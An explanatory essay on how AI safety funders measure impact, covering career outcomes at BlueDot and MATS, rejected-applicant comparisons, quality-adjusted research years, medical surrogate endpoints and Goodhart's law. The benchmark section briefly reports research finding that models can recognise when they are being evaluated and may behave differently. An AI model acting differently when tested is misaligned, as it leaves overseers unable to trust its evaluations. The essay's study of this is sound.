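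Of the 105 additional people, 85 wrote in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 intended to do something else or had no plans. BlueDot believes that most of these 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

The cost per success depends heavily on which of these people count:

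| People counted | Number | Share of the 342 | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alumni working on AI safety in 2024 | 123 | 36% | £1,220 |
| The increase since they joined the course | 105 | 31% | £1,430 |
| Those who had no such plans when they applied | 20 | 6% | £7,520 |

At £7,520 each, 20 extra careers would still be very cheap, because that is far less than a researcher's annual salary. But the 20 is a guess. It could be too high, because public interest in AI surged between 2022 and 2024, and some of these people might have changed direction anyway after trying a chatbot. It could also be too low, because some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot does not report what happened to the 108 applicants who got no offer, which would have been a useful check.

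The course may have added more work through the 85 than through the 20, depending on how much time it saved the 85. If it brought each of them into the field six months early, it added about 42 years of work. If the 20 stay for five years each, they add 100 years. The 85 would contribute slightly more than that if the course saved each of them 15 months. BlueDot does not say how many months it thinks the course saved.

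80,000 Hours makes a bolder estimate for BlueDot's whole history. It says that BlueDot has reached over 7,000 people, and that close to 1,000 of them work full-time in AI safety today. It reasons that even if the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 1,000 is a count, but the 10 per cent is an assumption that 80,000 Hours chose to look modest. BlueDot's figures for 2022 imply about 16 per cent (20 of 123). Neither percentage allows for other people who might have filled the same jobs.

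MATS is much more selective, which makes its raw counts harder to interpret. It had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026). *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertises that the programme has supported 446 fellows and about 80 per cent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. But anyone selected from such a competitive pool probably has other options in the field.

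The fellows' own accounts suggest that many of them did. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes a cohort of 63, who were asked what they might have done that winter instead and could give several answers. Twenty-four per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 per cent said a job at a technology company outside alignment. Research without a mentor may well be worse than research with one, so the programme could have a large effect on people who were already committed, but that effect would not show up in the share of alumni working in the field.

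In his reply to Thomas-Walters, MATS director Ryan Kidd cites an older survey of MATS alumni in which 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Ten per cent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. Thomas-Walters objects that the 78 per cent combines two quite different answers and that only 46 per cent of alumni replied. If everyone had answered, the share could have been anywhere from 36 to 90 per cent.

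Thomas-Walters gives particular weight to another answer, in which 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She suspects that such motivated people would have entered alignment research anyway, and that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people instead of how much it helps them. This is plausible, but the answer could also mean that fellows got something from MATS that they couldn't find elsewhere and would have given up a summer's income for it.

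The latest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS describes it as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. Even that upper bound is unclear, because the table shows that between 83 and 100 per cent of respondents in each cohort work at an AI safety organisation, whereas the written summary gives 50 to 80 per cent or more. In the summary, MATS also ranks connections and credentials above skills among the programme's benefits, although skills were the most common answer, with 32 mentions. Until MATS resolves these discrepancies, the survey adds little to what the older one showed.

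Kidd's main defence is that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety quickly, and that it never claimed all of them would otherwise have stayed out. That aim is reasonable, but a programme meant to save time needs a different measure. It should report how many months it saves and compare that with the months the fellowship takes. What alumni work on also matters, since some may speed up AI development.

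### Using rejected applicants as a comparison

None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published any comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one published its full cost per outcome. She used AI for the initial search, then checked each figure against the live page. Some evaluations are private. Kidd says, for example, that Coefficient Giving has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, which included a response rate and a full cost per outcome but no comparison group.

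Most programmes score their applicants and reject the majority. As a cheap remedy, Thomas-Walters proposes comparing those who just missed the cut-off with those who just passed. The two groups should be similarly able and motivated, so a large difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme. An evaluator could use public sources such as LinkedIn to check who in each group works full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. A *regression discontinuity design* refines this by plotting outcomes against scores and measuring the jump at the cut-off. Programmes would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications this way.

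The method works only if scores near the cut-off are mostly noise, and there is some evidence that they are. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues on a ten-point scale, once early on and again later. The changes between the two ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two strongest performers had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

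Suppose that after eighteen months, 30 of the 40 people just above the cut-off work in AI safety, compared with 20 of the 40 just below it. The programme would advertise a success rate of 75 per cent, but its estimated effect would be 25 percentage points. Because the groups are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 45 points. Most real cohorts are no bigger, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data from several programmes. At MATS, mentors rank their own applicants and there is no single final score, but the people on its waiting lists would make a natural comparison group.

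A commenter who has worked with ML4Good raised a more serious problem. In a class of 15, the organisers expect the best three to have more impact than the other 12 combined, and a comparison at the cut-off leaves those three out. Thomas-Walters answered a similar comment by saying that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may do most for people at the margin. She may be right about whether they enter the field, but the programme could still help a strong applicant enter it a year earlier or found an organisation, as Hobbhahn did. She accepts that a funder can use her design to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but that it is less suited to deciding whether the programme should exist.

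Comparing graduates with rejected applicants can also overstate a programme's effect if the graduates take jobs the others would have got. Suppose there are ten safety jobs, a programme accepts ten of twenty equally good applicants, and employers always prefer its graduates. All ten graduates get jobs and none of the rejected applicants do. The comparison shows an effect of 100 percentage points, but the field has the same number of researchers as it would have had without the programme. Evaluators therefore need information about vacancies as well. If rejected applicants join a similar programme instead, the comparison understates the effect, because it measures only the difference between the two programmes.

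Kidd resists another commenter's stronger idea of choosing fellows by lottery from among the best applicants. His reasons are that mentors volunteer their time and insist on picking their own fellows, and that he thinks very advanced AI may be only a few years away. These are fair objections to a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters points out, they do not apply to looking up people MATS has already rejected.

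### Quality-adjusted research years

Even a perfect comparison group would show only how many people a programme brought into the field, but funders also want to know how valuable those people's work is. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that does research and trains researchers, commissioned models to compare very different programmes on one scale. The unit was the *quality-adjusted research year* (QARY). One QARY is a year of work (50 weeks of 40 hours) by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, doing research now at peak productivity. The research must be as relevant to safety as work on making models withstand inputs designed to fool them (adversarial robustness).

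The models convert all other research into this unit with a series of weights:

- A professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one.
- Ability is relative to the average machine-learning researcher.
- Relevance is relative to adversarial robustness. CAIS gave a weight of 10 to research on trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden in a model.
- Productivity varies over a career, and each year's work counts only to the extent that the person is likely to remain in AI.
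- Research loses 20 per cent of its value for each year that it lies in the future.

For one participant, the calculation is:

QARYs = role × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time spent on research × relevance × productivity × chance of staying in AI × time discount)

The benefit of a programme is the sum, over all participants, of this total with the programme minus the total without it. In the simplest example, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers and moves each of them from irrelevant work to work with a relevance of 0.01 for 60 years. Before the other adjustments, the benefit is 0.6 QARYs per researcher and 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars.

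The model's estimates of cost-effectiveness varied widely. CAIS held a social event on safety at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for about $5,200. The event produced an estimated 150 QARYs, or 29,000 per million dollars. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a research competition with prizes, cost $65,000 and produced an estimated 26 QARYs, or 390 per million. The estimate for paying a talented scientist to study trojans for a year was 170 per million.

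CAIS published the estimates after each stage of the calculation, so it is possible to see where the gap between the social and the competition comes from:

| Factors included so far | Social, QARYs per $1 million | Competition, QARYs per $1 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 34,000 | 1,800 | 19 |
| Participants' roles | 77,000 | 690 | 112 |
| Ability and relevance | 394,000 | 5,500 | 72 |
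| Productivity, staying in AI and time | 29,000 | 390 | 74 |

Most of the gap comes from the cost per participant, which was about $15 for the social and about $300 for the competition. Weighting participants by role multiplies the ratio by another six, because the social attracted more professors while many of the competitors were engineers. If a professor counted as two scientists instead of ten, the gap would shrink considerably. The remaining adjustments affect both programmes similarly.

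The size of both numbers depends on how far each programme shifted people's later research, and CAIS had little evidence about this. It asked people involved in the programmes for their beliefs, then adjusted the answers for consistency. For the competition, it assumed that 2 per cent of the later research by scientists, professors and PhD students moved towards trojans. For the social, the total of 150 QARYs works out at about half a research year for each of roughly 300 attendees, including anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A reader who checked the code found this figure surprising and asked where it had come from. The modellers say that the method is not robust for such an important quantity, and recommend that future evaluators compare participants' research records with those of a control group.

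The guess of half a year could be much too high without changing the ranking, because the social would match the competition even if each attendee gained only about 14 quality-adjusted hours of relevant research over a whole career. But the true effect could be zero, because people who go to a safety social at a machine-learning conference are probably interested in safety already, as were the 85 BlueDot students who had planned to enter the field before they applied.

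The discount rate also affects comparisons between programmes for different groups. At 20 per cent a year, research done eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might finish a PhD, is worth only about a sixth as much as the same research done today. This is partly why programmes for students scored between 4.7 and 340 QARYs per million dollars, while those for working researchers scored 390 or more. CAIS justified the discount by arguing that research subfields grow exponentially at first, so early work has more influence. Someone who thinks the most useful safety work has to wait for more advanced models could reasonably value later research more, which could reverse some of the rankings. QARYs also don't count the work of politicians or campaigners, so they can't be used to compare MATS with ControlAI.

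A donor could not have bought 29,000 QARYs by spending $1 million on socials. That figure is based on one event with a budget of $5,200, and only a limited number of professors at a conference would attend another. CAIS concluded that socials scale much less well than workshops or competitions, and that a donor with a large budget should probably fund several kinds of programme at once.

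## When a proxy can stand in for the outcome that matters

Careers, research years and signatures are all proxies. Medical researchers have done the most precise work on when a proxy can replace the final outcome, because relying on the wrong one can kill patients.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced irregular extra beats. Some drugs suppressed these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed the extra beats in each of 2,309 patients. One of three drugs did so in 1,727 patients, whom the researchers then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide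 had died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0 per cent). The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

Journal Watch (1991), a digest of medical research, reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial randomised only patients whose extra heartbeats had already responded to treatment, so the drugs had the effect on heartbeats that doctors wanted.

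People can also overgeneralize from a proxy's failure. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines wrongly extended CAST's warning to a related drug and to kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Most of CAST's patients had recently had a heart attack, and few had received the procedures that now restore blood flow to the heart. Whether a proxy works depends on the treatment and the patients, so its success or failure in one trial may not carry over to other treatments or patients.

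### Prentice's criteria

A proxy is a *surrogate* if an intervention's effect on the proxy reliably predicts the intervention's effect on the final outcome. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for this, which researchers usually write as four conditions. Let W be the intervention, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome. P(Y | S) is the probability of each value of Y among people with a given value of S.

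| Condition in words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The intervention changes the surrogate | P(S \| W) ≠ P(S) |
| The intervention changes the final outcome | P(Y \| W) ≠ P(Y) |
| The surrogate is related to the final outcome | P(Y \| S) ≠ P(Y) |
| Once the surrogate is known, the intervention gives no further information about the final outcome | P(Y \| S, W) = P(Y \| S) |

The last condition, that Y and W are independent given S, is the most demanding. For the heart drugs, it would mean that patients with the same number of extra beats had the same chance of dying whether or not they took the drugs. In fact, patients on the drugs died more often despite having fewer extra beats.

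People who defend a proxy often have evidence only that the intervention changes it and that it correlates with the outcome. The heart drugs passed both tests. Checking the last condition requires data on the intervention, the proxy and the final outcome for the same people, and anyone who has such data can already see whether the intervention worked. A trial that confirms this condition is therefore mainly useful for evaluating later interventions.

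Passing the test is not conclusive either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the test ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is different from setting that value in an experiment.

### The surrogate paradox

A *surrogate paradox* occurs when an intervention improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses the heart drugs as its main example and lists three situations that can produce the paradox. Any of the three could arise with the weight-security scorecard.

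The intervention may have an effect that bypasses the surrogate. Suppose that publication raises the average score by ten points, and that each point cuts the yearly chance of theft by 0.05 percentage points. The ranking also shows thieves which companies are weakest, and this adds 0.8 percentage points on average. The total effect on the chance of theft is then:

10 × (−0.05) + 0.8 = +0.3 percentage points

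The scorecard increases theft even though the average score improves and higher scores make theft less likely. For a company with a 3 per cent yearly chance of theft, the chance rises to 3.3 per cent. If one theft in ten leads to serious harm costing $10 billion, as in the earlier calculation, the scorecard adds $30 million a year to expected losses across ten companies. It would have to raise scores by 16 points to avoid adding to those losses.

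The non-profit could avoid this by sending each company its score privately. It would lose the pressure from press coverage, but thieves would learn nothing. Even if private scores rose by only two points, the chance of theft would fall by 0.1 percentage points instead of rising by 0.3.

A surrogate can also mislead an evaluator when it shares a common cause with the outcome. Suppose that half the companies are well run, score 70 and have a 1 per cent chance of theft each year, while the other half are badly run, score 40 and have a 3 per cent chance. The score therefore predicts theft. The badly run companies, embarrassed by their scores, then write the missing policy documents, which raises their scores to 70 but changes nothing else. The average score rises from 55 to 70, but the average chance of theft stays at 2 per cent. An evaluator who relied on the earlier pattern would expect it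 to fall to 1 per cent. The chance of theft would rise if writing the documents took engineers away from monitoring.

This example also fails Prentice's last condition, because the same score indicates a different risk of theft once an intervention has helped to produce that score. Before the scorecard, a company with a score of 70 had a 1 per cent chance of theft. Afterwards, the average for companies with that score is 2 per cent, because half of them are badly run.

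Finally, the intervention may change the surrogate at some companies while the surrogate affects the outcome at others. For example, scores might rise by 20 points at five large companies, where the score doesn't affect the chance of theft because the only serious attackers are foreign intelligence services that get in regardless. At five small companies, each point cuts the chance of theft by 0.1 percentage points, but scores might fall by 5 points because these companies stop competing for a good rank. The average score would then rise by 7.5 points, but the average chance of theft would also rise, by 0.25 percentage points, because it would rise by 0.5 percentage points at the small companies and stay the same at the large ones.

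VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, examined how researchers could avoid such reversals. According to *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, he proposed asking whether the treatment might harm patients by another route, whether confounding might explain the link between surrogate and outcome, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in people whose outcomes don't depend on it. If the answer to all three is "probably not", researchers can have more confidence in the surrogate. Answering these questions takes judgement, but an evaluator can ask them about a proxy even when there are no outcome data.

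When researchers have a set of past trials, they can estimate the probability that a new one will show the paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues explain that this probability depends on the size of the effects as well as on how closely they correlate. Even with a strong correlation, some risk remains if the treatment's usual effect on the outcome is close to zero, because a small error can then change the sign of that effect. The risk is low when the effects are large and in the right direction, even if the correlation is weak. Advocacy and public rankings probably have small effects on any one company, so the risk is higher for them.

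### Predicting for patients and predicting for treatments

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways a proxy, or surrogate, can be related to an outcome. *Individual-level surrogacy* means that patients with better results on the surrogate tend to have better outcomes, which helps a doctor predict how a patient will do. *Trial-level surrogacy* means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate tend to have a larger effect on the outcome, which helps a researcher judge whether a drug works. Any group of patients can provide evidence of individual-level surrogacy, but showing trial-level surrogacy requires several randomised trials.

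Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the tissue removed at surgery contains no invasive cancer. In a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with this complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events seen in the other patients. But trials in which a drug produced more complete responses did not reliably show fewer relapses or deaths. The treatments' effects on complete response could account for only 3% of the variation in their effects on these events (trial-level R² = 0.03).

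Survival without a relapse was a much better surrogate for overall survival in patients who received a targeted drug after surgery for one type of breast cancer. Across 8 trials with 21,480 patients, the trial-level R² was 0.85. A surrogate this good lets researchers judge a treatment sooner, because relapses happen earlier than deaths. It took about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

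Buyse and colleagues also point out that people react to a surrogate when they see it. Doctors may give stronger treatment to a patient whose tumour did not disappear, which can erase the survival advantage of the drug that cleared more tumours. Similarly, if regulators inspected every company that scored below 50 and made it fix the worst gaps, low scorers might suffer no more thefts than high scorers, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the score measures nothing. Proxies can also fail because the people being judged try to raise them.

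A surrogate can also become less reliable over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 in 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. More drugs had become available to patients whose cancer had progressed, so progression predicted less about how long they would live. AI companies' products and defences change faster than cancer treatment, so a relationship between a proxy and theft that held in 2023 may no longer hold.

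### The surrogate index

If one proxy captures only part of an intervention's effect, several together may capture more. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The method needs two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records who received the intervention and what happened soon afterwards. The other follows people long enough to record the final outcome, but need not record who received the intervention.

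The calculation has three steps:

1. In the long-running data, estimate how the short-term measures predict the final outcome.
2. Use that formula to predict the final outcome of each person in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the control group from the average prediction for the treated group.

In the simplest version, the result is a weighted sum. Suppose that smaller classes raise maths scores by 2 points and reading scores by 1 point, and that the long-running data link each maths point to a 0.6 percentage point higher chance of finishing school and each reading point to 0.4. The predicted effect on finishing school is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6 percentage points. The data determine the weights, so researchers don't have to decide how much reading matters compared with maths.

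The method assumes that assignment in the experiment was random or as good as random. It also assumes *surrogacy*, which is Prentice's last condition applied to all the measures together, and *comparability*, which means that people with the same short-term measures and background characteristics have the same distribution of final outcomes in both datasets. Athey and colleagues use online advertising to show how these assumptions can fail. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who don't want to buy. Adding the time visitors spend on the seller's website should reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

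Their main test used a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California in the late 1980s. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then recorded employment for nine years. Athey and colleagues pretended not to know the later results. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places and used it to predict the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The actual effect was 6.4 percentage points.

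| Quarters of data used | Effect so far (percentage points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme urged people to take any job they could find, and its effect was large at first but then faded. After six quarters, assuming that the effect so far would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by almost a factor of two, while the index was nearly right. The index's accuracy is impressive because people in Riverside differed substantially from those in the other places in ethnicity, past employment and past earnings.

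In the table, the index based on one quarter of data gave an estimate of 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of only 0.3, which is precise but far from the true effect. Researchers with only that quarter's data could not have known that they needed five more. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of results. Some of the agreement also arises because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, whereas no proxy for AI risk is part of the outcome it predicts.

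*Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) studied the same programme again, using another way to estimate the index. Its predictions came closer to the true effect when it used 32 quarters of data instead of 16, and when it added earnings and welfare payments to employment. Simply projecting the average effect of the first 32 quarters forward still gave an estimate outside the confidence interval for the long-term effect. Adding measures helps if each one captures something the others don't, so five measures of publicity would be little better than one.

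### When the assumptions fail

Researchers who have only the two separate datasets cannot test surrogacy or comparability, because they never see the intervention and the final outcome together. Athey and colleagues prove that if the final outcome can take any value, the data alone are consistent with an effect of any size. But if the intervention can change the outcome by at most some amount c among people with the same surrogate values, the true effect lies within c of the estimate, provided that comparability holds.

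The ten-point rise in the score predicts a fall of 0.5 percentage points in the chance of theft. If effects that bypass the score could be as large as 0.8 percentage points in either direction, the true effect lies between a fall of 1.3 and a rise of 0.3. The non-profit can be sure it is reducing the chance of theft only if it can argue that these other effects are smaller than 0.5. An evaluator could make this calculation for any proxy, and it would be more informative than a general warning that the proxy is imperfect.

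Companies that run many experiments have checked the assumptions directly. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability. One likely reason is that some interventions continue after the short-term measurements end. A customer who still gets a discount in week eight will behave differently from one who doesn't, even if both ordered equally often in the first three weeks.

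Their alternative treats each past experiment as a single data point. It finds past experiments whose early effects resembled those of the new one, then uses their later effects to predict the new one's. In their test, they predicted effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. This method relies less on surrogacy, but it requires many finished experiments, and nobody has run a comparable number of campaigns for AI regulation and recorded their long-term effects.

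*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) corrects for hidden factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome. In a job-training study, for example, motivation might affect both early employment and later earnings. The correction uses two further measurements that carry information about the hidden factor, such as a test before the training and a survey afterwards. When Hung and Chen applied it to the US training programme Job Corps, their estimates closely matched the experimental results in cases where the standard index was biased. The method still assumes that the training affects later earnings only through the measured surrogates. No further analysis of the same data can reveal an effect that bypasses them, so the scorecard's publisher could not use this method to find out whether the scorecard was helping thieves.

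An index can also be good enough for choosing between options even if its estimate for each is inexact. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used one to choose which subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. A targeting rule based on six months of payments and reading habits did about as well as one based on the actual long-term results, and better than one that simply maximised short-term measures. They estimate that their approach raised revenue by $4–5 million over three years. Funders of AI safety work similarly need to know which grant is better more often than they need the exact effect of each, so an error that affects every grant equally would do little harm. But errors may differ between kinds of work, for example if a proxy overstates the effect of videos but not of courses.

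### Four proxies for work on AI risk

The same questions apply to the four figures below, which AI safety organisations and their funders already use. None has a validation comparable to those in medicine.

| Proxy | What it should predict | What could break the link | Has anyone checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of a safety paper | AI developers adopt the method | Academics cite work that companies never use, and papers in a growing field collect more citations | No well-known study compares citations with adoption |
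| Viewer minutes | Viewers change their careers, votes or pressure on politicians | Viewers enjoy the videos and do nothing, or already agreed with them | Researchers have compared costs per minute, but have not followed viewers to see what they do |
| Scores on safety benchmarks | Models do less harm in use | General capability raises the score, or models behave differently outside tests | Researchers have checked scores against capability, but hardly against harm |
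| Number of models tested before release | Developers fix or hold back dangerous models | Testers have too little time or access, or developers ignore what they find | Not systematically, because developers seldom publish what a test changed |

Testing whether citations predict adoption would take fairly little work. A researcher could take 50 safety methods published in the same year and search developers' technical reports for evidence that the methods are in use. If the most cited methods were no more likely to appear than the rest, funders should give citations much less weight. Companies do not report everything they use, so the search would miss some adoption, but this would matter less if it affected highly cited and rarely cited methods equally.

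The number of models tested measures an institute's activity, not its effect on risk. If one institute tests twenty models and no developer changes anything, while another tests two and persuades a developer to fix a serious flaw before release, the second has done more to reduce risk, but the first looks ten times as productive. Developers may also offer outside testers the models they feel most confident about. Tested models would then look safer than untested ones even if testing achieved nothing, just as high-scoring companies looked safer because they were well run.

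### Safety benchmarks and general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether better scores on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, reflect progress on safety. They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score that combined its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with capability. Many correlated closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in general capability as an advance in safety.

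When a benchmark is closely tied to capability, greater capability raises a model's score and can also make the model more useful to a criminal or harder for people to oversee. Scores and danger may therefore rise together, with capability as their common cause. A funder who pays for research that raises scores on such a benchmark may get an improvement that the next model would have brought anyway.

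A benchmark that correlates with capability can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people, whether its developer achieved this through safety research or by training a larger model. The correlation casts more doubt on whether safety research caused the improvement than on whether the model improved. A low correlation is not enough to validate a benchmark, because random scores would not correlate with capability either. It is more informative to compare versions of the same model with and without a safety method, and then look at harmful behaviour outside the benchmark.

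A later paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not predict its behaviour with real users, so scores may not be comparable even among models of equal capability. The 2024 study examined what else raises the score, but it could not establish whether a good score predicts behaviour in real use.

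### Viewer minutes

In *How Cost Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen estimated how much several YouTube channels achieve per dollar. They started from total watch time, which is a better measure than views because a person who leaves after five seconds adds almost nothing. They then multiplied the minutes by weights for audience quality, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how important that message is for AI safety, and divided by cost to get *quality-adjusted viewer minutes* per dollar.

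An invented comparison shows how much depends on the weights. Two channels each spend $10,000 on an episode:

| | Popular animation | Specialist interview |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Average minutes watched | 5 | 30 |
| Minutes per dollar | 250 | 60 |
| Weights for audience, fidelity and message | 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 5 × 0.9 × 0.9 |
| Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar | 50 | 243 |

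The animation looks about four times as good as the interview before weighting, but the interview looks almost five times as good afterwards. The ranking depends on someone's judgement that a specialist's minute is worth five of anyone else's. If the interview's audience had a weight of 1, the interview's total would be about 49 and the two channels would tie.

These estimates still make it easier to spot a channel that spends a lot and reaches almost nobody. They also include value judgements as numbers, which a critic can replace. But viewer minutes don't measure how much a video reduces risk. As with the clickbait advertisement, a more dramatic title may bring in people who watch without taking an interest in the subject. The proxy could also miss harm, for example if a video about the power of future AI leads a talented student to join a company and make its models more capable.

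A channel could improve on this by following a random sample of viewers. It could ask them what they remember after a month, and whether they have taken a course, applied for a job or written to a politician after a year. With enough viewers, it could combine minutes watched, return visits and correct answers into something like a surrogate index that predicts later action. The channel would estimate the weights from what the sampled viewers did, and could apply them to new videos as long as the new audience resembled the old one. It would still need a comparison group to find out how many of these people would have acted without the videos.

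### Validating a proxy when the final outcome has never happened

All of these methods need past cases in which someone observed the final outcome. Prentice's last condition requires outcome data within a single trial, and the surrogate index requires them in the long-running data set. Trial-level surrogacy needs even more data, because each trial counts as only one observation. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2026) explains that this approach treats past trials as a random sample from a population of trials, such as all the large COVID-19 vaccine trials that researchers could have run in 2020 and 2021. A surrogate that works in those trials may be justified in another trial of that kind, but not in one with a different vaccine mechanism or new variants of the virus.

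No AI catastrophe has happened, so an evaluator can't compare campaigns' effects on signatures with their effects on the chance of extinction, or check whether companies with better scores caused fewer disasters. Using smaller harms such as fraud instead would be the kind of extrapolation that Stijven and Gilbert warn against.

An evaluator can still validate a proxy against the next step in the chain. The scorecard's publisher could ask the ten companies to let hired testers try to reach their weights. If the testers succeeded at four of the five lowest-scoring companies and one of the five highest-scoring, that would be some evidence that the score reflects real defences, although ten companies are too few to be confident. The publisher should then send the testers back to companies whose scores have risen. If a company's score has risen from 40 to 60 but the testers get in as easily as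 before, the higher score probably reflects paperwork.

This is a real gain because it could expose a useless proxy within a year. But a chain of steps can fail as a whole even if each step has been validated. Better scores might keep testers out of the large companies while most thieves go after the small ones. The testers would also miss the danger that the ranking helps thieves choose targets, since the non-profit tells the testers which companies to target. The companies' records of attempted break-ins before and after the ranking is published each January would be better evidence of that danger.

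ControlAI's signatures could be tested the same way with little effort, because Parliament publishes speeches, questions and votes. An evaluator could match each signatory with a parliamentarian from the same party who had shown a similar interest in AI but had not signed, and compare what the two did over the following year. If signatories did no more than their matches, there would be little reason to expect another hundred signatures to lead to a law.

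## What happens when the measured actors respond to the measure

The surrogate in the heart-drug trial failed because it had never captured everything the drugs did, and the patients had nothing to gain from having fewer extra beats. A proxy can also be accurate at first and stop working once somebody gains from raising it. Suppose that before the weight-security scorecard existed, every company's security team spent 40 per cent of its effort on documentation and 60 per cent on monitoring who used the weights. Larger teams did more of both, so an evaluator who measured only documentation would have ranked the companies correctly. Once journalists publish that ranking, a company can climb it by moving staff from monitoring to documentation. Testing the proxy on data from before the scorecard would not reveal this weakness.

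### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Central bankers had found stable statistical relationships between the money supply and interest rates, and hoped to use them to control the growth of money. Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Banks and borrowers adapt to the new policy, so this can happen even if nobody cheats. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its popular wording in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

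The psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. In one of his examples, police officers reduced the crime rate during a crackdown by recording crimes as less serious than they were. In another, a contractor whose pay depended on pupils' test results taught them the answers to questions on the test. A company that falsely claims to log all access to its weights corrupts the scorecard in Campbell's sense. The scorecard can also distort a company's security work by leading it to move staff from monitoring to paperwork, even if the company reports everything truthfully.

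People now use "Goodhart's law" for almost any failure of a proxy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separate four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and only one of them requires anybody to respond to the measure:

- *Regressional*: a high score is partly luck. If real differences and random errors contribute equally to the spread of scores, a company 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points above average in real security.
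- *Extremal*: a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. More access logs help up to a point, after which nobody has time to read them.
- *Causal*: the score and the outcome share a cause, so raising the score does nothing for the outcome.
- *Adversarial*: people with aims of their own respond to the measure, and their response weakens its link with the outcome. This is gaming.

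An evaluator can reduce the effect of luck by averaging a company's scores over several years, but averaging does little about gaming, because a company that games its score one year will probably do it again the next.

### The multitask model

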